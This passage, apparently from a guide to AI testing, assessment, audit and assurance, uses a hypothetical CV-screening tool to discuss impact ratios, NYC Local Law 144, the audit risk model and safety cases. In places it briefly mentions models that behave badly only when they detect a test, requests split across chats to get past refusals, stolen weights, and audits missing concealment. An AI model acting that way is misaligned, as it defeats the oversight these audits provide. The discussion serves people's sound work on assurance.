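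The duty also does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a critique by a coalition of digital-rights groups, points out that systems already on the market by then may escape the full rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

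The European Union now also lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment, which covers the handling of personal data under an older law. In this assessment, they may refer to or copy in sections that already meet one of the new duties. EDRi accepts that this could avoid duplication but fears that organisations will cite the older document and skip the rest of the new assessment. For the CV tool, a data protection assessment might thoroughly cover who can open the stored CVs but not what happens to people with career breaks.

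### How wide a question to ask

An assessor can ask anything from "what could go wrong?" to "is this ratio above 0.8?". Bogen divides the range into four bands:

- Exploratory work looks for harms without being bound by a fixed list. The assessor might interview rejected applicants and see what comes up.
- Structured work goes through a set list, such as the rights in a charter, and asks how the tool could affect each one.
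- Focused work examines one harm in depth. To study sex discrimination, the assessor might combine test results with the history of the training data and observation of recruiters at work.
- Specific work measures one thing in a defined way, such as the impact ratio that New York City's law requires.

The impact ratio is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 20% of men and 15% of women clear the cut-off, the ratio for women is 0.75. In US employment testing, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as a warning sign.

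Exploratory assessments can find things that nobody knew to look for. In one of Bogen's examples, social scientists and developers conducted an open-ended study of an AI system in a hospital and found how much it depended on nurses to interpret its recommendations and pass them on. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed this. But exploratory work is expensive to do well, and outsiders can't easily tell whether an assessor looked hard enough. An organisation assessing itself can avoid awkward topics and then use the incomplete result to justify going ahead.

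Specific findings are easier to act on. Bogen cites Gender Shades, a study that compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis systems across groups defined by gender and skin tone. Its researchers say this approach led three major companies to reduce the disparities substantially. But a specific measure can detect only what its designers had in mind, and a company may improve its score without fixing the underlying problem.

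People can disagree about an assessment even when it uses a precise measure. When an outside monitor examined the US lending company Upstart, the monitor and the company could not agree on how to treat statistical uncertainty when deciding whether a less discriminatory and equally accurate model was available.

In 2021, CDEI instead distinguished compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, which is an open-ended inquiry into how the system works. It classed impact assessment and red-teaming as risk assurance, and associated only compliance assurance with independent examiners.

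The two schemes overlap, but Bogen sorts work by the breadth of the question, and CDEI by whether there is a standard to meet. The paired-CV test, for example, covers a narrow question with a defined measure, so it belongs near the specific end of Bogen's scale. CDEI, however, puts it in the risk group because it can show how a system treats people even when there is no standard to meet. If the employer and the tester agree on a pass mark, the same 300 trials can serve as a compliance check.

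CDEI suggests compliance checks for basic problems that recur in many settings and impact assessments for problems specific to one setting. Under this approach, a standard test could check every CV tool for name bias, and each employer would assess its own cut-off, recruiters and appeals.

### Do assessments change decisions?

Critics object that assessments are forecasts written by people who want the project to go ahead, and that nothing happens if the forecast is bad.

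The evidence for the second point is fairly strong. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest at companies that build the most capable AI, where safety teams can face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. An employer that has already paid for a CV tool has a milder version of the same conflict.

FRA interviewed organisations that develop or use potentially high-risk AI systems, as well as experts. The 38 interviews, held between summer 2024 and early 2025, covered uses of AI in five EU countries. None of the organisations assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also looked at bias. No interviewee working on employment systems mentioned the right to work or to choose an occupation.

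Those organisations were not necessarily hiding anything, and some said they needed templates or training. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before the EU's new duties applied, so the study is better evidence of practice before those duties than of how well a legal requirement would work. FRA concluded that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise.

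The critics' claims about consequences are true of some schemes but not others. Canada attaches duties to each impact level. The EU provision requires an organisation to report its results, but sets no risk level at which the organisation must abandon the system.

Defenders reply that only open-ended work finds harms nobody foresaw. The career-break problem partly supports them, because the name test could run for 30,000 trials without revealing it. But complaints from applicants or monitoring after launch could also reveal it, although by then the tool would have rejected people.

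The reply also leaves much of the criticism unanswered. It justifies asking an open question, but the critics object to who answers it and what happens afterward. Bogen treats breadth and independence as separate choices, so an outsider could carry out an exploratory assessment. An employer could also do the assessment itself, but include former applicants, publish the result and commit beforehand to delaying the launch if certain harms are found. These measures don't make the forecast accurate, so the assessor needs to revisit it once the tool is in use.

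Some assessments in the broad sense have clearly changed what companies did. Gender Shades is one example. Brundage and colleagues describe another, in which AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in some AI models before release, and the developers then fixed them. In both cases outsiders showed companies particular faults, so the cases are weaker evidence that the narrow kind of assessment, in which an organisation writes down its own expectations, changes what companies do.

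FRA's interviews did not measure whether an assessment had led anyone to change or abandon a project. Researchers could study this using Canada's procedure, under which departments answer the same questions at the design stage and again before production. Comparing the two sets of answers would show which safeguards a department had added in between. Researchers would still have to ask the people who made the decision whether the questionnaire was the reason.

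## Audit: examining evidence against stated criteria

Before an audit of the CV tool starts, somebody has set criteria for what the tool and the people running it must do. The auditor looks for evidence of whether they met those criteria, rather than asking what could go wrong. Unlike an assessor, who can finish with a list of concerns, an auditor has to reach a finding on each criterion, even if the finding is that the evidence isn't enough to tell.

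Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, separate audits from assessments in much the same way, because people who rely on an audit need a definite outcome to act on. Their procedure for auditing AI systems borrows heavily from financial auditing. They disclose that they all work for a business that sells such audits, so they know the work firsthand and stand to gain if it becomes more common.

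### The steps of an audit

Suppose the employer has used the CV tool for a year, and its contract with the software company calls for an annual audit. The auditor and the two companies first agree on the object: the tool as the employer used it from January to December, including the upload form, the cut-off and the recruiters' handling of appeals. They also agree on the criteria, which in this case come from the contract:

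- Men and women must clear the cut-off at rates no more than five percentage points apart.
- The software company must tell the employer about every model update at least 14 days beforehand.
- A recruiter must reread a rejected CV within ten working days if the applicant asks.
- A named person at the software company must be responsible for bias and able to delay a release.

The auditor then plans the work, using a questionnaire and a few interviews to learn how the tool operates and where mistakes are likely. If software installs the updates automatically but a busy employee writes the notices by hand, the auditor should spend more time on the notices.

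In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the auditee (the organisation under examination) next submits documents for each criterion. The auditor reads them, asks for more documents or interviews where there are gaps, and forms a preliminary opinion. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is true, for example by reading message logs or watching the auditee's staff repeat a calculation.

To check whether every update was announced, the auditor should start from the software company's release log and look for an email to match each entry. Say the log lists 12 updates and the employer has emails announcing nine of them. The auditor would find three updates with no notice. An auditor who started from the emails would confirm that the nine announced updates took place but miss the other three.

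The employer's register lists 600 appeals, too many to read in full, so the auditor reads a random 60 and finds that recruiters answered nine of them (15%) late. With a sample of that size, the late share of all 600 could plausibly be from about 7% to 27%. The auditor should also compare the register with the inbox that applicants write to, because a sample from the register can't include appeals that nobody entered.

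Before publishing, the auditor shows both companies a draft so that they can correct errors of fact. The software company produces one of the missing notices, which it had sent on time to the employer's legal department. The auditor confirms this and changes the number of missing notices from three to two. The employer asks the auditor to call the late appeals "minor", but the auditor does not change that finding because the request concerns the conclusion rather than the facts. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a formal chance to correct facts and protection against pressure on the conclusions.

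The findings might look like this:

| Criterion | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rates no more than five points apart | The year's scores: 6,600 of 30,000 men (22%) and 3,400 of 20,000 women (17%) cleared the cut-off | Met |
| Notice of every update | The release log, compared with emails | Not met: 2 of 12 updates had no notice |
| Appeals answered within ten working days | A random 60 of the 600 appeals | Not met: 9 of the 60 were late |
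| A named person can delay a release | A job description, an interview and the record of one delayed release | Met |

Lam and colleagues want the published report to state whether the auditee met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. They also want it to disclose what the audit excluded, whether the auditor was independent, what work the auditor did and how much confidence that work justifies.

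Deciding the overall outcome takes judgement. Whether the CV tool fails the audit after failing two criteria out of four depends on whether those failures are material, an accounting term for serious enough to affect a reader's decision. Financial auditors choose from four standard opinions, including a "disclaimer", in which the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why. In 2024 Lam and colleagues found no widely accepted set of opinions for AI audits. The only regulation they knew of that specified the possible outcomes was the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets out three.

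The audit also leaves out anything the criteria don't mention. The tool could still be marking down people with career breaks, and this auditor would have had no reason to check for that.

### Documents, tests or both

The auditor in this example never ran the CV tool. All of the evidence came from interviews and records, including records of the scores the tool had produced during ordinary use. If the contract had also required that scores not depend on the applicant's name, the auditor would have needed a test.

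An audit can also consist entirely of tests. If the name rule were the only criterion, the auditor could run the 300 pairs of CVs, compare the failures with the agreed limit and report the finding. A tester could run the same pairs without conducting an audit.

When an audit does need tests, either the auditor or the auditee can run them. In what Lam and colleagues call "direct assessment", the auditor tests the system. In "indirect verification", the auditee tests it and the auditor examines how well it did so. Lam and colleagues prefer verification, partly because a company may have hundreds of algorithms and an auditor can't retest them all. They also argue that auditors who run the tests lack the distance to judge those tests impartially, but they concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping.

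Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want auditors to be able to choose their own measures instead of simply confirming the ones a company has picked. If the software company tested its tool only on tidy, single-column CVs, an auditor who just checked the arithmetic would confirm the results without finding out how the tool handles other CVs.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Lam and colleagues' criteria for hiring tools require the auditee to define and describe its data and to justify what it counts as a good outcome for an applicant, so an auditor who applied them properly should notice the tidy CVs. Verification therefore works best where good public criteria already exist. Few such criteria exist for the most capable AI systems, so their auditors have more reason to run some tests directly.

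### Rival definitions

People who agree on these steps still disagree about which work to call an "audit", partly because they disagree about what can be audited. In the international standards for certification bodies, "audit" generally refers to examining management systems, and "evaluation" to examining products. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard that covers how an organisation governs its AI. An auditor could find that the software company conforms to it without measuring how the CV tool treats anybody, so a customer would be wrong to treat the certificate as a judgement of the tool.

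NTIA defines an AI audit more broadly, as an evaluation of "performance and/or process against transparent criteria". The check on update notices and the test of names both qualify. NTIA also allows an audit either to verify a company's claims or to judge whether a system is trustworthy regardless of those claims. It is less clear about who may do the audit, because it accepts that organisations can audit themselves but then says it will use the word only for independent evaluations.

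Practitioners differ in a similar way. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Ten of the organisations did only "governance" audits, which typically covered a client's procedures across many AI systems. Five did only "algorithmic" audits, which covered the data, performance and results of particular systems. Four did both, and the other four sold auditing software.

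Writers also disagree about where the criteria may come from. Lam and colleagues accept only standardised, public criteria drawn from a law or similar framework. Schiff and colleagues include audits against a company's own AI principles, which were common when there was little regulation to audit against.

The work that is hardest to classify is done by researchers and journalists who examine a system from outside, usually without the company's permission. They might submit invented CVs, open false accounts or ask volunteers to share what a website shows them. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts this work as auditing and traces the term "algorithm auditing" to methods for detecting discrimination on online platforms.

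Lam and colleagues don't count outside investigations as audits, for two reasons. They require an auditor to have formal access to the system, which outsiders lack. They also distinguish the two by purpose. An outside investigation exposes faults and puts pressure on a company to fix them, whereas an audit in their sense gives the public "comfort" through certification. They accept that the outside work is valuable and object only to calling it an audit.

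The argument from access is only partly convincing, because the access an examiner needs depends on the criterion. Someone who sends 300 pairs of CVs through the public upload form has enough evidence to judge whether names matter. That evidence may be better than an invited auditor's, since the company had no chance to prepare. But no outsider could find the two updates that the software company failed to announce. If an audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria, a planned test of the name rule counts as one, but an open-ended search for embarrassing results does not.

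Some outsiders don't want formal access. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access "can actually be a trap", because the view from inside is so limited. Other interviewees complained that platforms grant access only after researchers explain what they plan to study, which warns the company.

Auditing a company's systems without its permission also carries risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data from volunteers. The company suggested that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission required this, but backed down from that claim when the commission called it inaccurate. Auditors in the United States also worry that an anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, could make it a crime to break a website's terms of service for research.

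### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law on hiring tools specifies an audit very narrowly. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. The department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists the conditions for using a covered tool: it must have had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit must be public, and candidates or employees must receive certain notices.

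An independent auditor must conduct the audit and, at a minimum, calculate disparate impact, meaning how far a tool's results differ between groups. The law requires this calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men (40%) and 240 of 800 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

The law sets no pass mark. As Lam and colleagues point out, a tool doesn't have to pass its audit for the employer to comply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.30, and keep using the tool. The familiar warning level of 0.8 comes from older US guidelines on employee selection. A low ratio could still help someone suing under ordinary discrimination law.

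The choice of measure can also change the verdict. In the contract audit, 22% of men and 17% of women cleared the cut-off, so the gap met the five-point limit. But the impact ratio for the same figures is 0.77, which is below the warning level.

The ratio alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If a tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is again 0.75, but selecting one more woman would close the gap. With 1,000 men and 800 women, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in 10,000 times if the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate.

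The ratio can also mislead when the data combine different jobs. The 400 men and 240 women could have come from these two:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse supervisor | 375 of 750 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Data analyst | 25 of 250 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |

Within each job, the tool selects men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because half of the women, but only a quarter of the men, applied for the job that was harder to get.

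The opposite mistake is also possible. A tool could have a ratio of exactly 1 and still reject well-qualified women while accepting poorly qualified ones in their place, because the calculation doesn't measure whether applicants could do the job. The calculation also isn't required for groups defined by age, disability or time away from work.

Scoring tools such as the CV tool raise another problem, because the city's rule compares the shares of each group that score above the median, regardless of the employer's cut-off. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer admits only the top fifth, 240 men and 160 women might get through, and the ratio would be 0.67.

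Lam and colleagues try to fill some of these gaps. Their audit for the New York law has 14 criteria. Eight concern the disparate impact analysis, including its statistical significance. Three cover whether somebody in the organisation is accountable for the risk of bias, and three cover whether the organisation has assessed that risk properly.

In one example, a risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. The auditor checking the numbers should then ask whether the ratio counts everyone the tool lists or only the people on that page.

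The law requires none of these additions, and an auditor who insists on them may lose business. Lam and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve. They say auditors in New York have an incentive to meet only the minimum standard of independence in the rules.

### Whether employers complied

Few employers published anything at first. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find only five companies' results about ten weeks after enforcement began.

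*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a larger search, in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The lack of a published audit does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in employment decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may believe that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders cannot tell which.

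The few published audits are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because an employer whose auditor finds a low ratio has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law never covered it.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the department. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had found one instance of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17, as the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

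DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Part of the difficulty was that the department struggled to spot violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to a press release that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished.

The 17 cases are possible violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate compliance across the city. The comparison with the department's single finding is more informative, because it suggests that a low number of recorded violations is weak evidence of how many employers comply.

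The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, with more money and staff and a new analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement could produce many more published audits, but each could still examine nothing beyond the impact ratio.

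### Right about the object, wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues treat abstraction errors as a central danger in auditing the companies that build the most capable AI. They describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one product can mislead readers about the company:

- The auditor examines only the most visible system. An AI company may also have test versions, models adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The software company might sell a second CV tool, tuned for call centres, that no auditor has seen.
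- The auditor examines a configuration that people don't use, or soon stop using. The model may stay the same while the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, and the employer could change who gets through simply by raising its cut-off.
- The auditor finds each part safe and assumes the whole is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may help with it in pieces across several, or when other software lets it act over a long period. The reverse also happens, since strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use.
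- The auditor examines the wrong boundary. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights poorly guarded. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor had approved.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the main object of the audit and to examine its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. A company that can't account for its computing power may have a training project or an internal system that the auditor doesn't know about. Governance records and interviews help the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. For instance, a risk report deserves less weight if the person who wrote it stood to lose a bonus if the launch was delayed.

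Auditing a whole company is slower and more expensive than auditing a product, and it is harder to write clear criteria for a safety culture than for an impact ratio. A company can also be the wrong unit to audit. Even a perfect audit of the software company would miss the cut-off, because the employer sets it.

Brundage and colleagues accept that some audits will cover only one component, provided that auditors relate their conclusions to the larger picture. For the CV tool, the report could say in one sentence that the auditor examined one version at one employer, and name the company's other products as outside the audit. This would keep readers from assuming that the audit covered more than it did.

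*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. It attributes the crashes to failures of integration: Boeing updated the control software and put it into service without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. Aircraft makers have had dedicated audits of how parts fit together since the 1960s, and the paper examines whether AI has anything similar.

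A literature review screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that treat the connections between parts, or between a system and its surroundings, as central to an AI audit. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Together, the 58 documents set out to assess 33 qualities, such as fairness, robustness and trust, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. One study claimed to audit AI systems that classify skin cancers but measured only the models' accuracy.

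Davis and colleagues conclude that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing. Their review doesn't cover the last two years because they ran their searches in November 2024. They also searched mainly academic databases, which contain few of the audits that companies pay for.

### What auditors do in practice

Interviews give a better view of paid work, though the main studies are now several years old. Schiff and colleagues interviewed their 34 auditors in 2022, before New York began enforcing its law and before the EU adopted its AI Act. They found that AI audits followed the same broad stages of planning, performing and reporting as financial audits. But an audit could last a few weeks or more than a year, and auditors and clients often renegotiated its scope.

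The auditors talked mostly to data scientists, engineers and managers, and much less to the public or vulnerable groups. They focused on identifying risks and checking models, especially for bias. Several also built models to improve a client's accuracy or reduce its bias. That may have helped the client, but any of these auditors who later audited the improved model would have been checking their own work.

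Almost all of the reports were for the client's internal use, and publication was mostly hypothetical. Many auditors had no specific measure of an audit's success. When interviewers pressed them, some cited clients who had acted on the recommendations, and others cited only having delivered the report.

Ojewale and colleagues studied the tools that auditors use. They interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023, counting checklists and guides as well as software. More than 180 of the tools help to set or manage standards, and more than 110 help to measure performance. Only two help auditors communicate their results. The catalogue covers mostly English-language tools from Western organisations, so it may miss others.

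Despite all those standards, practitioners wanted clearer ones. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 auditors in which only 7% used a standardised framework for an entire audit. Some of the interviewees found the available checklists too vague, while others thought they focused too much on fairness and neglected privacy or whether a product worked at all.

Difficulty getting usable data was one of the most common complaints. An auditor in government said that 90% of the work was finding out what the tables and columns in a database meant and whether it made sense to combine them. The researchers found no tool designed to help auditors with this. The CV tool's auditor could easily have the same problem if "rejected" meant one thing in the software company's records and another in the employer's.

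Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments, as of December 2025, of the companies that build the most capable AI. Most evaluators had only black-box access, and they usually examined a system once and did not re-examine it after updates. They paid far more attention to models than to how companies manage risk, much as the auditors of 2022 had concentrated on bias and model performance.

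## Assurance: giving other people grounds for confidence

An employer that buys the CV tool can't easily repeat the software company's tests, and a rejected applicant never sees them. Both have to decide whether to believe what others tell them about the tool. Assurance is meant for outsiders like these. It turns the evidence that testers, assessors and auditors produce into a conclusion they can use.

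### A claim, an examiner and a reader

In the accounting profession's model, a responsible party makes a claim, a practitioner examines it against criteria, and an intended user relies on the practitioner's conclusion. Suppose the software company claims that, in 2026, changing only the name on a CV would have altered the result for fewer than 2% of applicants. The company is the responsible party, an accounting firm could be the practitioner, and the employer is the intended user.

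The software company is still responsible for the tool and the claim after the practitioner has approved the claim, and the practitioner is responsible only for the conclusion. The employer still has to decide whether the claim is the one that matters.

In *Taxonomy*, written for ForHumanity, a charity that drafts audit rules for AI, Carrier and Brown (2021) use these roles to separate assurance from advice. In their scheme, assessment and consulting contracts have two parties, and the practitioner works only for the client. In an audit or assurance contract, the practitioner acts for the intended users, writes a report for them and may be liable to them if the conclusion is false. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron and WorldCom and was effectively bankrupted by its liability. They judged that most services examining AI at the time were at best assessments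 or consulting, whatever their sellers called them.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of confidence, each with its own wording. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the company's statement about names is correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and words the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong."

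For limited assurance on the CV tool, the practitioner might read the software company's test report, ask the engineers how they chose the CVs, and look for odd jumps in the monthly figures. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would probably also take a new sample of CVs, rerun the test, and confirm that the employer used the version that was tested. If an engineer had quietly discarded some failed trials, the rerun might reveal the problem, but the questions and the check of the monthly figures could easily miss it.

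Readers tend to infer too much from the negative wording. "Nothing has come to our attention" is only as reliable as the search behind it, just as a clean test result is only as reliable as the trials behind it. Reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee either, and the profession attaches no fixed percentage to either level.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors do have a simple model for deciding how much work a given level of confidence takes:

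audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

- Audit risk is the chance that a claim is materially wrong and the auditor approves it anyway.
- Inherent risk is the chance that the claim would be materially wrong if the company had no checks of its own.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's checks fail to catch such an error.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's work then misses it too.

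Say the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, puts inherent risk at 0.8 because the subject is difficult, and puts control risk at 0.5 because the company's checks are mediocre. Then

0.05 = 0.8 × 0.5 × detection risk

so detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125, or 12.5%.

Out of 1,000 similar claims, 800 would be wrong without any checks. The companies' own controls would catch and correct half of them, leaving 400. The auditor would miss 12.5% of these 400 and so approve 50 wrong claims, or 5% of the original 1,000.

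The chance that a claim with a clean report is wrong is slightly higher than 5%. If the auditor never rejects a correct claim, the auditor approves 650 of the 1,000 claims (200 that were right from the start, 400 that the companies corrected and 50 with errors the auditor missed), and 50 out of 650 is nearly 8%.

The auditor can turn the permitted detection risk into an amount of work. The software company's claim about names is false if the true rate is 2% or more. If the rate is exactly 2%, the auditor needs 103 independent trials to bring the chance of a clean run below the permitted 12.5%. An auditor who found the company's controls worthless would set control risk at 1 and need 138 clean trials. If the controls were excellent and control risk were 0.1, the auditor would need only 24. This is why auditors spend time on a company's procedures before they test anything.

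Nobody can yet estimate these numbers reliably for AI. Financial auditors can learn from decades of accounts that later proved wrong, and even they often just rate a risk high, medium or low. AI auditors have no comparable record of how often developers' claims are false or their internal checks miss a problem. Detection risk is even harder to estimate, because the 103 trials deal only with bad luck in sampling. No number of trials will reveal a fault that the test can't show, such as bad behaviour that stops whenever the model detects a test.

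The last two factors can also be linked. Detection risk concerns only the errors that got past the company's controls. If the auditor runs the same benchmark as the company, the benchmark will miss those errors again. Detection risk is then close to 1, and audit risk in the example rises from 5% to 40%.

Accounting firms still sell assurance on AI. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a paper, written with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), that argues for accountants' role in this work. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* advertises an "AI Risk Report" that the accounting firm prepares under the AICPA's standards. Those standards make evidence-gathering and reporting more disciplined, but they can't supply the missing failure rates, so for now confidence in such a report depends on the practitioner's judgement.

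### Three meanings of the word

Outside accounting, "assurance" often has a looser meaning. The British government uses it to cover measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. Kim and colleagues use it for a continuing examination meant to improve the system.

| Who uses the word | What counts as assurance | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | An engagement in which a practitioner examines a claim for intended users | A conclusion with limited or reasonable assurance |
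| The UK government | Any work that measures, evaluates or communicates trustworthiness | A test score, an impact assessment, an audit report or a certificate |
| Kim and colleagues | Repeated examination of a system and of how people built it, from first idea to monitoring | A grade, with recommendations for improvement |

A benchmark score that the software company publishes about its own tool would count as assurance under the broad British definition. An accountant would call it a claim that still needs assurance, and Kim and colleagues would treat it as one item of evidence.

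Kim and colleagues say they took their distinction from business accounting, where, as they describe it, an audit checks records and assurance also examines the processes that produce them. Accountants draw the line somewhat differently. They treat an audit of financial statements as one kind of assurance engagement, and auditors routinely examine processes. Kim and colleagues depart from accounting mainly in tone. They want assurance to be "proactive", possibly voluntary and aimed at improvement, and they associate audits with punishment after the fact.

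The procedure begins by naming the people in each of six roles, from the leaders who commissioned the system to the communities it affects. The examiner interviews them about every stage of the system's life, collects data, code and documents, and grades each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Process and outcome get separate grades. In the report, the examiner then gives the whole system one of four overall ratings. The first means that the examiner didn't have enough access to judge.

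The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked what they thought of it.

The interviews turned up things that a test of either model would have missed. At the private firm, one employee blamed the project on the business's eagerness to show it was doing something with AI, and another described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool. At the housing agency, one person who worked with the system wanted to know how it later affected applicants but had no way to find out.

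This is a very small test of the framework. The first system helped shape the grading scale, so it could hardly test that scale independently. The firm had already abandoned that system when the researchers arrived. They interviewed nobody from the communities that either system affected and collected no performance data, so they tested only the process half of a method whose main claimed advantage is that it covers both halves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory. Their funding came partly from a university centre that PwC sponsors.

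The experts mostly found the framework sound, but one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any of their former employers agreeing to third-party assurance. Three worried about mistakes, such as different examiners giving the same system different grades.

### Must criteria be binary?

ForHumanity's remedy for inconsistent grading is to write criteria that allow only two answers. Carrier and Brown define a binary rule as one that lets an examiner determine conclusively whether an organisation complies. They use the word "audit" only for checks against such rules. In their scheme, checks against softer guidelines, such as the OECD's principles for AI, can be assurance but not audit.

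They accept that a binary rule can leave the method open. For example, a rule might require the employer to train every recruiter to use the CV tool. The employer either has trained them all or has not, but it may choose classes, online lessons or both.

ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* bases its argument for binary rules on the auditor's incentives. An auditor who is liable for wrongly declaring compliance will presume non-compliance when a criterion is ambiguous, so even a careful company could fail a criterion such as "the tool must be fair".

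An auditor who depends on the client for next year's fee has the opposite incentive, and may well interpret an ambiguous criterion in the client's favour. This weakens ForHumanity's prediction about which way auditors will lean but supports the conclusion, because a vague criterion lets either incentive influence the auditor's judgement.

The bigger difficulty is that binary rules favour things that are easy to check. Every recruiter may have clicked through the online lesson and learned nothing. A rule that required understanding would be closer to what the employer wants, but somebody would have to decide how much understanding is enough. If they set a pass mark for a quiz, the auditor is then checking quiz scores rather than understanding. Financial auditors use criteria that need judgement, such as whether a company is likely to stay in business, and rely on training, case law and second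 opinions from colleagues to apply them. AI auditors have less of all three, so the case for binary rules is stronger now than it may be later. ForHumanity also has a stake in the outcome, because it licenses its rules to auditors and certifies the people who apply them.

### How a safety case organises evidence

Many claims about AI are too broad for any single rule to settle. Engineers usually support a broad claim with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer breaks the main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, then gives the evidence and assumptions for each.

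Suppose the software company claims that its upload form will cause no more than 50 wrongful rejections among the employer's 50,000 applicants next year. It divides the claim in two:

- Few of the 1,000 applicants with two-column CVs will lose out. In a retest after the repair, the tool made 2 errors in 200 such CVs.
- Few of the other 49,000 will lose out. The tool made no errors in 3,000 random CVs from this group.

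These two results don't establish the claim of 50. Two errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 3%, or 31 people, and 3,000 clean trials are compatible with a rate of 0.1%, or 49 people. At those upper limits, the total is 80. The company must run more trials or make a weaker claim. Laying out the argument also shows that it assumes next year's applicants will use the same layouts as this year's, which neither test checks.

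A reviewer can therefore challenge a particular step in a safety case, which is difficult with a folder of unconnected test results. The method's weakness is that the developer usually writes the case, and writes it to reach a favourable conclusion. The reviewer has to look for missing branches of the argument, such as one covering a third group of applicants who upload photographs of their CVs.

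### Four levels for frontier AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far a reader should trust an audit of a company that builds the most capable AI. A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Can miss |
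|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal information | Private tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that departs from the documents; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
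| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; logs, decision records and safety cases | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
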